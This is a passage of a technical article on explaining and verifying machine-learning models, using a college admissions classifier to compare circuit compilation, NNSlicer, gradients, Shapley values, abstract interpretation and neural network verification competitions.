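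$$P(\text{admit},x)-P(\text{reject},x)=\sum_s\big[P(\text{admit},u,s)-P(\text{reject},u,s)\big]\,P(v\mid s)$$

Since $P(v\mid s)$ is never negative, the sum cannot be positive for any $v$ if every difference in square brackets is negative. This test can miss some decisions that $u$ has already settled, because one value of $s$ may have a difference of the opposite sign even if the remaining features never give it enough weight to change the sign of the sum. The method then does unnecessary work, but its answer is still exact.

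The output is a circuit, a formula built from AND, OR and NOT. The method first collects the inputs that do not belong to the chosen class, which for the college means the rejected applicants. It then negates that circuit, turning each AND into an OR and vice versa. Negating the five reasons for rejection gives the admissions rule in this form:

(W or F) and (W or E) and (W or G) and (F or G) and (E or G)

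No fact appears on both sides of the same OR, so a program can explain a decision by deleting every condition the applicant does not meet. For someone with only work experience (W) and good grades (G), deleting F and E leaves "W and W and (W or G) and G and G", which simplifies to "W and G".

Deletion can miss reasons in circuits without this property. Suppose a different college admits people who have work experience and good grades, or who have no work experience but are first-time applicants. For a first-time applicant with work experience and good grades, deleting "no work experience" leaves only "work experience and good grades" as a reason. But being a first-time applicant with good grades would also guarantee her a place, whether or not she had worked. Deletion misses this second reason because work experience appears on both sides of the OR.

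When there are more than two possible decisions, the changes required depend on which decision someone wants. In an example from Zhang and Darwiche, a small network diagnoses a patient with type 2 of a disease based on high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate. If the patient's blood pressure were normal, the diagnosis would change to type 1. For type 0, at least two results would have to be different, such as normal blood pressure and a negative scan.

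Zhang and Darwiche tested their method on 554 problems from five networks with between 54 and 223 variables. It solved 492 within four hours each, compared with 166 for the 2019 method. One problem had 22 yes/no features, and therefore 4,194,304 possible inputs. The new method produced a circuit of 2,453 nodes in 30 seconds, while the older one had taken almost seven hours and produced 2,893 nodes. Another problem from the same network produced a circuit of five nodes.

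These tests used only 13 to 30 features at a time, although two of the networks had 60 and 117 variables that could have served as features. The worst-case time is still exponential, so success with 30 features doesn't imply success with 100, or with the thousands of pixels in a small photograph.

### Arrows, names and size

Even a complete and correct circuit leaves several things unexplained, including what causes what. The arrows in the college's network express which variables the model treats as independent. They run from the decision to the facts about the applicant, although being admitted doesn't give anyone work experience. So when a minimum change shows that the rejected applicant would get in with work experience, it describes what the program would do if only that entry on his form were different. It doesn't predict what would happen if he took a job, which might also affect his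 grades.

Similarly, an auditor could use a compiled version of the bank's mortgage model to determine whether a different address would ever change a decision, but not whether address is a proxy for race.

Another difficulty is the meaning of the variables. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that Bayesian networks seem easy to understand mainly because of their labels. In a textbook network about rain, a sprinkler and a wet pavement, replacing every label with a random string would leave the calculations unchanged. Labeling a variable "rain" doesn't guarantee that it tracks rain, just as calling a neuron a tree detector doesn't guarantee that it responds to trees.

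This objection applies most strongly to hidden variables. The college's "motivation" variable takes whatever values help the network fit the records, and these might have more to do with family income than with motivation. Compilation avoids part of the problem because the circuit contains only the input features. The college knows what "good grades" means because its staff record it according to a definition. But no one can tell from the circuit what the hidden variable represents, or whether it represents anything.

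One reader of that post agreed with its main point but thought the title was too strong, because size also matters. A model that needs five unlabelled parameters for a task is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but if the models need a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't understand either. This seems right, and suggests that people make the usual claim about Bayesian networks largely because they have small, carefully labelled examples in mind.

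Like program slices, diagrams and circuits can be too large for anyone to read. Individual explanations are shorter, but there can be many of them. In Marques-Silva and colleagues' experiments, a single decision had about 29,000 sufficient reasons on average, even though they stopped counting at a million. Each reason is correct, so someone still has to choose which to give the customer.

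## Tracing dependencies inside neural networks

The college's naive Bayes classifier multiplies an applicant's odds by one factor for each fact. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the college can write the same classifier as a single neuron:

$$\text{score} = 5.375W + 2.234F + 1.329E + 5.567G - 8.680$$

The model admits anyone whose score is at least 0. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds. Work experience, for example, multiplies the odds by 216, so it adds the logarithm of 216, or 5.375, to the score. The constant is the score of an applicant for whom none of the four facts is true. All sixteen decisions match those of the seven-line program.

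### Why every slice contains everything

An applicant with only work experience and good grades scores 2.262 and gets in. In the seven-line program, the dynamic slice for her case used only those two facts. In the neuron, the decision depends on the score, which depends on all four facts. A slicer therefore returns the whole calculation for her and for the other fifteen kinds of applicant.

The slicer's result is correct, because her score would be different if she had passed the exam. Once "W and G" succeeds, the seven-line program branches past the line that mentions the exam. The neuron has no branches, so even a "no" enters the sum, as a zero.

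Inner layers make this worse. A neuron typically receives values from every neuron in the previous layer, so chains of dependencies soon connect everything to everything. With ReLU, a neuron with a negative total passes on only a zero, but that zero still depends on the neuron's inputs. A slicer that dropped such neurons to reduce these dependencies would repeat the mistake that dynamic slicing makes with rejections. Inner neurons also have no predefined meanings, unlike the four inputs.

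Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduce NNSlicer, a slicer for neural networks, in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that an ordinary instruction either affects a value or doesn't, while almost every neuron affects a network's output to some extent. NNSlicer therefore searches for the neurons that affect the output most.

### How NNSlicer works

NNSlicer first runs the network on all the training data and records each neuron's average output. It then runs the network on the input of interest and subtracts each neuron's average from its output, which shows how unusual the neuron's response to that input is.

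A strong reaction may still have no effect on the output in question, so the last phase works backwards from that output. For each neuron $n$ already in the slice, the tool calculates the contribution of every neuron $i$ that feeds into it:

$$C_n \times \Delta y_n \times w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

Here $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta y_n$ are the two neurons' differences from their averages, $w_i$ is the weight between them, and $C_n$ is the contribution the tool has already calculated for neuron $n$. The tool discards the smallest contributions and records only the signs of the others, because sizes aren't comparable between different operations. It then repeats the process from the neurons it has kept.

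For one image, this took about 4 seconds on a network with 43,000 parameters and about 9 minutes on one with 11 million. Processing images in batches cut the larger network's time to about 40 seconds per image. These networks were small even for 2020. The same paper mentions a leading language model of the time with 110 million parameters.

Zhang and colleagues tested the slices in three ways:

- They trained a simple classifier to guess the network's answer from the slice alone, and treated any mismatch as a sign that someone had tampered with the image. Across 17 kinds of attack it caught every manipulated image that had fooled the network, and on average 83 per cent of its alarms were correct.
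- They removed 55 per cent of a network's weights, keeping those that mattered most for a few chosen categories. Accuracy on those categories was still around 80 per cent without any retraining.
- They hid the half of the parameters that mattered most for certain categories. An attacker who tried to restore the network by retraining it on 50,000 images got less than 10 per cent accuracy on those categories.

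So the slices contain information about which parts of a network matter for which answers. But none of the tests measured whether a person could learn from a slice why the network made a decision.

### Where to put the cutoff

The neuron is small enough to check this by hand. For the applicant with only work experience and good grades, the contributions are:

| Fact | Her value | Training average | Weight | Contribution |
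|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience (W) | 1 | 0.358 | 5.375 | 3.45 |
| First-time applicant (F) | 0 | 0.350 | 2.234 | −0.78 |
| Entrance exam passed (E) | 0 | 0.225 | 1.329 | −0.30 |
| Good grades (G) | 1 | 0.368 | 5.567 | 3.52 |

(The factors $C_n$ and $\Delta y_n$ are the same for all four facts, so they don't affect the ranking.)

If the slicer keeps contributions larger than 1 in either direction, the slice contains W and G, which together are exactly her sufficient reason. With a cutoff of 0.5, the slice also contains F, although she would get in whether or not she had applied before. We can tell that 1 is the better cutoff only because we already have the list of sixteen decisions, since nothing in the table shows it.

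NNSlicer's actual rule is to discard the smallest contributions as long as their total stays below a chosen share of the neuron's value. The exam contributes 13 per cent of her score, and the exam and first-time status (F) together contribute 48 per cent. A limit of 20 per cent would drop only the exam, and a limit of 50 per cent would drop F as well.

For some applicants, no cutoff gives the right answer. Suppose an applicant has everything except work experience. Her contributions are 3.52 for grades, −1.92 for work experience, 1.45 for first-time status and 1.03 for the exam. She gets in because of her grades, first-time status and exam, and having work experience would not have changed the decision. But the contribution for work experience is larger in absolute value than two of the three she needed. A cutoff of 1.2 would keep it and drop the exam, without which the college would have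 rejected her.

The more serious loss is soundness. When an ordinary slicer leaves out the postcode, it has proved that the postcode cannot affect the decision. NNSlicer ranks what probably matters and drops the lowest-ranked parts, so it can leave out an input that changes a decision. Suppose the neuron had a fifth input, for living in a certain district, with a weight of −0.3. Its contribution could never exceed 0.3 in magnitude, so a cutoff of 0.5 would remove it from every slice. But an applicant with work experience, a first application and a passed exam scores only 0.258 without it, and the college would reject her for living there. Proving that F and E are irrelevant to the first applicant's decision requires a method that covers all their possible values.

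### Splitting a network into modules

Later researchers have tried to divide whole classifiers into modules, one for each possible answer, so that engineers can test or replace each module separately. Earlier studies judged these modules mainly by their accuracy on test data. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) objects that two equally accurate models can still give different answers in close cases. It therefore requires the modules to agree with the original network on at least 90 per cent of the fifth of inputs nearest to the boundary between two answers. The modules must also be at least 30 per cent smaller than the network and overlap with one another by no more than half.

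Only one combination of network and task passed: BERT, a language model, sorting texts into 14 categories. The modules disagreed with it on 5 per cent of the close cases. When BERT sorted news articles into four categories, they disagreed on 21 per cent. Two image networks failed in every configuration. One existing method for removing weights agreed with BERT on 99 per cent of close cases, but its "modules" were almost identical, overlapping by 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models separate into modules and image models don't, but one success in two language tasks is weak evidence for that.

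Neurons may also be the wrong units to separate. Suppose one inner neuron computes W + G and another computes W − G. Each mixes the two facts, so a slicer that goes neuron by neuron can't separate them. But their sum depends only on W. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes how a network can keep its functions separate in such combinations even if every neuron has several functions. Attribution graphs for language models also trace learned combinations instead of individual neurons.

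### Gradients

When every input affects the output, an analyst can still measure how much each one does. The measure that takes the least computation is the gradient of the output with respect to each input, instead of each parameter. For the neuron's score, the gradient with respect to each fact is that fact's weight, so it is the same for every applicant.

The gradient of the admission probability $p$ with respect to an input is that input's weight times $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The applicant with all four facts has a probability of 0.9971, and her gradient for work experience is only 0.016. Yet without work experience her probability would fall to 0.6105. The gradient correctly measures the effect of tiny changes, but the application form only allows yes or no.

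*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this as a general objection to gradients. It also objects to methods that delete or replace inputs, because the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

A method called integrated gradients deals with confident models by adding up gradients along a straight line. As *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) explains, the line runs from a chosen reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$. The score for input $i$ is

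$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Compared with a baseline applicant who has none of the four facts, an applicant with all four gets 0.37 for work experience, 0.15 for first-time status, 0.09 for the exam and 0.38 for grades. Apart from rounding, these values add up to the difference between the two applicants' probabilities.

### Quantitative input influence

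In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) measure an input's influence by replacing it with a value drawn at random from the population, keeping the other inputs fixed, and recording how often the decision changes. In their example, a moving company's program considers both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. If randomising gender doesn't change how many women the program approves, but randomising lifting ability does, the program is relying on lifting ability.

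For the applicant with only work experience and good grades, replacing her work experience with a random applicant's changes the decision whenever the random applicant has none, which is 64.2 per cent of the time. The figure for grades is 63.2 per cent. For first-time status and the exam it is exactly zero, so the method corrects the contributions' error here. The method uses only the program's decisions, so it would give the same numbers for the hand-written code.

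For the applicant with all four facts, however, every influence is zero, because no single change would get her rejected. When Datta and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people have high incomes, they found that no single input had any influence for more than half of 19,537 people. They therefore also randomise *sets* of inputs and measure how much an input adds to each set's influence. The Shapley value, which also appears in training data attribution, averages these additions over every possible order of changing the inputs.

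For the applicant whose four facts are all "yes", we change the facts to "no" one at a time in a random order and credit the one whose change gets her rejected. Of the 24 possible orders, work experience and grades each get the credit in eight, and first-time status and the exam each get it in four, so their Shapley values are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

With more inputs, Datta and colleagues estimated the average from random samples. This took between 7 and 10 seconds per person for three of their four models and 42 minutes for the fourth. One report concerned a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom the model had classified as low-income despite capital gains of over $14,000. The most influential inputs against him were marital status, family relationship and education, not the ethnicity or country of origin he might have suspected.

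### Shapley values and irrelevant facts

SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, also computes Shapley values, but usually from the model's average output when some inputs are fixed. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows how this can mislead, using a model with two yes/no inputs. If the first is yes, the output is 1, whatever the second is. If the first is no, the output is 1.5 when the second is yes and −0.5 when it is no.

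For someone with two yeses, the first input alone guarantees an output of 1. But fixing it before the second input raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and fixing it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so the first input gets a SHAP score of zero, while the irrelevant second input gets 0.25.

Létoffé and colleagues propose a different starting point, in which a set of inputs is worth 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. An input then scores zero exactly when it is in none of the sufficient reasons. For the applicant with only work experience and good grades, those two inputs score 1/2 each and the other two score zero.

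This again makes it hard to tell whether a set guarantees a decision. For complex models, their tool checks only a sample of inputs, so an input with a score of zero could still matter outside the sample. When they compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, the average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small iris dataset. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the simpler datasets.

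### Compared with whom?

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both depend on a baseline. For the neuron's score, the two methods agree if they use the same baseline. Each fact gets its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's. With the training average as the baseline, these are the same four contributions as before. Other baselines give the applicant with only work experience and good grades very different results:

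| Baseline | W | F | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with none of the facts | 5.38 | 0 | 0 | 5.57 |
| Average applicant | 3.45 | −0.78 | −0.30 | 3.52 |
| Applicant with all four facts | 0 | −2.23 | −1.33 | 0 |

Work experience is one of the two most important facts in the first row and has no importance in the last. Every row is correct, because each explains a different gap. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) states that "changing the baseline changes the question being answered". *FRInGe* (2026) describes methods that average over many baselines, which makes the results less dependent on any single one. Someone still has to choose the population of baselines.

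In the United States, this choice can determine which reasons a rejected borrower is given, because lenders must state their principal reasons for turning someone down. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure uses Shapley values to compare the borrower with an approved reference profile and reports the factors with the largest shares of the difference.

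Suppose the college used this procedure for the rejected applicant who has only the exam and good grades. If it compared him with an admitted applicant who also has work experience, it would tell him he was rejected because he has never worked. If it compared him with a first-time applicant who was admitted without work experience, it would tell him he was rejected because he has applied before. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the threshold for approval, because it shows where the person fell short. The first-time applicant is the closer of the two, so the college following their advice would give the rejected applicant his earlier application as the reason, which he cannot change.

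They also give an example in which dividing up a joint effect hides a useful reason. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to a borrower's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the borrower no reason to check it.

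### Testing whether the scores are faithful

Attribution methods often give different results for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5. They argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because each builds in different assumptions. They want researchers to report those assumptions along with the scores.

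Researchers also test scores for faithfulness, meaning how accurately they reflect the model's behaviour. One common test removes the inputs included in an explanation and checks whether the model's confidence falls. Another keeps only those inputs and checks whether the confidence holds up. If either of two facts is enough for admission and an applicant has both, an explanation that includes only one of them passes the second test but fails the first. A third test checks how well the scores predict the effects of changes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of these three tests can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is for.

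A test can also miss differences that matter to users. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models of physical systems, compared two baselines, zero and each sample's average. They produced very different explanations of the same prediction, but the choice did not meaningfully change the faithfulness score.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a model by changing each feature and measuring the effect on the output. The correlation between the SHAP scores and the sizes of these effects was only 0.26 to 0.28. The scores did not reliably predict whether changing a feature would raise or lower the output.

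## Proving what software and neural networks do over a range of inputs

Attribution scores can suggest that the exam hardly matters for an applicant with only work experience and good grades, but they can't prove it. Two methods for analyzing conventional software can prove claims like this. Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values, such as all exam marks from 0 to 100, and bounds every possible result. Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of numbers and finds which conditions lead to each outcome.

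### Running code on intervals

Suppose the college also uses exam marks to decide how long admitted students wait for a room:

```
1  read mark
2  if mark >= 60: bonus = mark - 60
3  else: bonus = 0
4  wait = 1000 / (bonus + 10)
```

The program would crash if line 4 divided by zero. To rule this out, an abstract interpreter starts with the interval [0, 100], which contains every possible mark. Line 2 sets the bonus only for marks from 60 to 100, so the bonus there is in [0, 40]. Line 3 sets it to 0. The program can reach line 4 either way, so the interpreter merges the two results into the smallest interval that contains both, which is again [0, 40]. One pass therefore shows that the divisor is in [10, 50] for every mark, including fractions, and so can't be zero.

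The analysis is sound because each interval contains every value the variable can take. But it may also contain impossible values, and merging is a common cause:

```
1  if W: a = 1, b = 0
2  else: a = 0, b = 1
3  c = 10 / (a + b)
```

The sum of `a` and `b` is always 1. After the merge, though, the tool has only the interval [0, 1] for each variable, with no record that `a` is 0 only when `b` is 1. It therefore puts the sum in [0, 2] and warns of a possible division by zero.

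Loops can keep the analysis from ever finishing. If a loop adds 1 to a counter, the counter's interval grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on. After a few rounds, the tool therefore replaces the growing upper limit with infinity. This is safe but crude, and the tool can often use the condition that ends the loop to lower the limit again.

### Running code on unknowns

In symbolic execution, the tool gives the four facts about the applicant no values at all. Whenever the program reaches a test, the tool follows both outcomes and writes down the condition for each. The seven-line admissions program has three paths:

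| Condition | Decision | Kinds of applicant |
|---|---|---|
| W and G | Admit | 4 |
| Not both W and G, but F and E and (W or G) | Admit | 2 |
| Neither test succeeds | Reject | 10 |

To check that nobody gets in without either work experience or good grades, the tool adds "no W and no G" to the condition of each path that ends in admission. It then passes each formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Both formulas are contradictory, so the property holds. If a programmer had typed the rule wrongly, the solver might have found an applicant who breaks the property, and the programmer could have run the program on that applicant to see the error.

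A path condition guarantees its decision but, like a dynamic slice, can include tests that made no difference to the outcome. For example, the second path's condition includes failing the first test, although passing it would also have led to admission.

The main obstacle is the number of paths. Each additional test can double it, so 30 tests in a row can produce more than a billion paths, and a loop can add a path for every number of times it might repeat. Tools often explore only some paths, which can find errors but proves nothing about the rest.

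The neuron has no tests before its final comparison, so symbolic execution finds a single formula for the score. The condition for admission is that this formula is at least zero, which only restates the neuron's definition. In a network with inner layers, each ReLU in effect tests whether its input is positive, so a network with *n* ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ paths.

### A proof about the admissions neuron

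Intervals are more useful here. Suppose work experience and good grades are both true, while first-time status and the exam could each be anything from 0 to 1. The neuron's score is then in

$$5.375 + 2.234\,[0,1] + 1.329\,[0,1] + 5.567 - 8.680 = [2.262,\ 5.825]$$

The whole interval is above zero, which proves that work experience and good grades are enough for admission. Trying all four combinations of the two open facts would be just as easy. But with forty open facts, that would be impractical, while the interval calculation would still need only one multiplication per fact.

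A tool can use such proofs to find a sufficient reason. For the applicant with all four facts, it starts with everything fixed and frees one fact at a time:

1. It frees first-time status and then the exam. The score stays above zero both times, so neither is needed.
2. It also frees work experience. The interval becomes [−3.113, 5.825], which includes rejections, so the tool fixes work experience again.
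3. It frees good grades instead. The interval becomes [−3.305, 5.825], so the tool fixes grades again too.

That leaves work experience and good grades. If the tool had freed work experience first, it would have found her other sufficient reason that includes good grades, which consists of first-time status, the exam and good grades.

The neuron also satisfies the invariant that symbolic execution proved for the code. If an applicant has neither work experience nor good grades, the score is in [−8.680, −5.117], so the college always rejects them. All these intervals have exact endpoints because each fact enters the sum only once.

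### Keeping track of relations

In networks with inner layers, one input usually reaches the output by several routes, which makes the intervals too wide. For example, if two inner neurons both compute ReLU(*x*) for an *x* between 0 and 1, each neuron's output is in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic therefore puts their difference in [−1, 1], although the difference is always 0.

This can make a proof fail. Suppose the college's network computes the usual score, adds 3 × ReLU(F) and subtracts 3 × ReLU(F). The extra terms cancel out, but the interval for applicants with work experience and good grades widens to [−0.738, 8.825], so the tool can no longer prove that those two facts are enough.

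Linear bounds avoid this by describing each neuron's output in terms of the inputs. If F is between 0 and 1, ReLU(F) equals F. The tool then has 3F − 3F, which cancels to 0, so the proof works again.

Cancellation is incomplete when a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. For *x* between −1 and 1, no single straight line matches ReLU(*x*), so the tool puts one line above it and one below:

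$$\tfrac{1}{2}x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}x+\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves 1/2, so ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) is in [−1/2, 1/2]. That is half as wide as [−1, 1], though the exact answer is 0. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, but a slope of 0 would give [−1, 1] again. Leading tools therefore adjust the slopes automatically to get the tightest final bound.

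Passing such bounds from layer to layer is called bound propagation. Other tools use zonotopes to track how values are related. A zonotope expresses each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so an unknown that appears in two values can cancel when they are combined. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that abstract interpretation can make "stupid mistakes" when its ranges are far too wide, but that it works well in practice.

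### Splitting uncertain ReLUs

When the bounds are too loose to settle a question, a tool can split it into cases. For ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) with *x* between −1 and 1, there are two:

- If *x* is at least 0, both neurons output *x*, and the difference is 0.
- If *x* is below 0, both neurons output 0, and the difference is again 0.

The two cases together prove that the difference is always 0.

In this method, called branch and bound, the tool first calculates bounds for the whole problem. If they don't settle it, the tool picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, creates a case for each sign, and calculates new bounds for each case. It closes any case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the others further. Meanwhile, it looks for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. For ReLU networks, a complete method of this kind will eventually find a proof or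 a counterexample, though rounding can cause complications.

With *n* uncertain ReLUs, there can be up to $2^n$ cases. One well-known set of test networks, for avoiding aircraft collisions, has 300 neurons per network. If all of them were uncertain, there could be up to $2^{300}$ cases, a 91-digit number. But many ReLUs have inputs whose sign is already certain for the range in question, and good bounds can settle a case long before the tool has split every uncertain ReLU. Tools can instead split the input range, which works well when the network has only a few inputs.

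### Results on software

SV-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify software automatically. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe 36,402 tasks in the programming language C. Each task combines a program with one of six properties:

- The program never reaches a given function, which programmers can use to mark an error.
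- It uses memory safely, for example by never following an invalid pointer.
- It frees all its memory before it ends.
- Its arithmetic on signed whole numbers never overflows.
- It has no data races, in which parts of a program that run at the same time access the same data in conflicting ways.
- It always terminates.

Each tool has 15 minutes of processor time per task. It earns two points for a correct proof and one for a real violation, and loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. Here are the winners' scores in five of the main categories, according to SV-COMP:

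| Category | Tasks | Winner | Share of maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching an error | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 55% |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 73% |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | Deagle | 82% |
| Overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 83% |
| Real software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 38% |

CPAchecker came second overall, with 46 per cent of the maximum points. Shares of points don't translate directly into shares of solved tasks.

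Abstract interpretation and symbolic execution have different strengths. Goblint and Mopsa, which use abstract interpretation, came second and third at proving programs correct, and Goblint earned all its points from such proofs. Symbiotic, which uses symbolic execution, was the best at finding violations.

Real systems are much harder to verify than small test programs. CPAchecker got full marks on 3,271 memory safety tasks from Juliet, a collection of short examples, but only 21 per cent on the real systems, which include Linux device drivers and standard command-line utilities. So even for rule-based software, automatic proof often fails on the kind of program people use.

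### Results on neural networks

The corresponding competition for neural networks is VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks, whose networks range from 275 parameters to 138 million. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while even GPT-2 has more than a thousand times as many.

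The competition had grown to 30 benchmarks by July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92 per cent. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

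A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds but never splits a problem, found only 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of splitting may not account for the entire difference.

The results for α,β-CROWN vary considerably between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
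| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Medium image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The tools have improved a lot on the collision avoidance problems. When researchers first tried to solve them, some problems took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

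The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Problems for the largest network in the table range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 numbers in an image, and a proof about one pixel covers a very small range of inputs. Transformers are hard even when they are small, because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, including multiplications of two values that both depend on the input. The transformer benchmark excludes problems that a basic method could solve, so 123 out of 200 understates how often the winner would succeed on ordinary images.

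Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may be an advance, but the benchmark is a weak test of it because its designers had removed problems for which they could find counterexamples. The competition would therefore have had little chance of catching a false proof. ACT received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks.

Verifiers can have bugs, and the competition includes problems designed to expose them. For one set, the designers trained networks to have counterexamples that are hard to find. In the main track, NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN received one.

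Rounding creates another gap between a proof and the running program. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round after each operation. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the limits exactly. If only the output misses, by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't treat its answer as evidence against another tool's proof, so both tools can still earn points. An input very close to the decision threshold may also get different answers on different machines.

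Developers can also make proofs easier by training a network to keep its bounds tight, though this tends to reduce accuracy. One 2026 benchmark used image classifiers trained in this way. One of them classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, a verifier could prove that the correct answer would survive any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classified 57.2 per cent of images correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent. Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

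### What the proofs are about

VNN-COMP's 94 per cent is not directly comparable with SV-COMP's 46 per cent of points, because the two competitions involve different tasks and score them differently.

SV-COMP's properties apply to whole programs, and most don't depend on what a program is for. Memory safety means the same thing in a device driver as in a compression tool. This makes the properties easy to state but limits what they guarantee. The admissions program could satisfy all six and still admit the wrong people. To rule that out, a programmer can write her own condition using the program's variables. For example, she can make the program call an error function if it admits anyone without W or G, then use a verifier to try to prove that the program never calls that function.

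An image classifier takes the brightness values of pixels as input and has no variables for ears or whiskers. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a cat. If someone could, that definition could be used to detect cats, and there would be little need to train a classifier.

Researchers therefore start from a photograph with a known label and ask whether the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by at most a small amount, such as 1/255 of the brightness range. This property is called local robustness. A proof of it covers an enormous number of images, but nearly all of them look the same to the human eye, and the proof doesn't extend to another photograph of the same object.

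Text has the same problem. The sentence classification benchmark includes questions that ask whether a chatbot is a robot, and requests for medical advice. Its designers paraphrased each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers, and computed the smallest box containing those lists. The verifier had to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box the same way. It succeeded for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. However, a counterexample might not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody thought of could be outside the box. The proofs also cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produced its inputs.

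People can write broader specifications when the inputs have a clear meaning. The collision avoidance networks take five measurements of the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state what advice the networks should or shouldn't give in whole classes of situations. Another benchmark covers safety properties across all the states a control system could be in. The networks in this benchmark have at most 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond single outputs to cover networks that repeatedly steer a physical system. It reports on four participating tools and 12 benchmarks.

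Some useful properties compare two inputs. The college's rule is monotone, so gaining a fact never gets an applicant rejected. The neuron's positive weights are enough to prove the same property. For a larger network, the verifier has to consider two related applicants at once, which the competition's specification language couldn't express directly until version 2.0 came out in 2026. One new benchmark tests monotonicity in collision avoidance networks, and four tools found violations in all 50 problems.

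### Proofs about language models

Verifiers for language models are at a much earlier stage. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) aims to tighten the bounds for transformers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores translating transformers into weighted automata, simpler machines that move between states and attach a number to each move. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 proposal to extend this kind of analysis to large GPT models.

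Another approach is to bound the probability of a bad answer to one prompt. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so a tool can multiply the probabilities of the words in an answer to get the probability of the whole answer. Suppose the tool has checked answers with a combined probability of 0.97, and the bad ones among them have a combined probability of 0.01. The unchecked answers have a combined probability of 0.03, so the total for bad answers must be between 0.01 and 0.04. These bounds are guaranteed even though the tool has not checked every answer. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a deterministic verifier, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) both pursue guarantees for language models.

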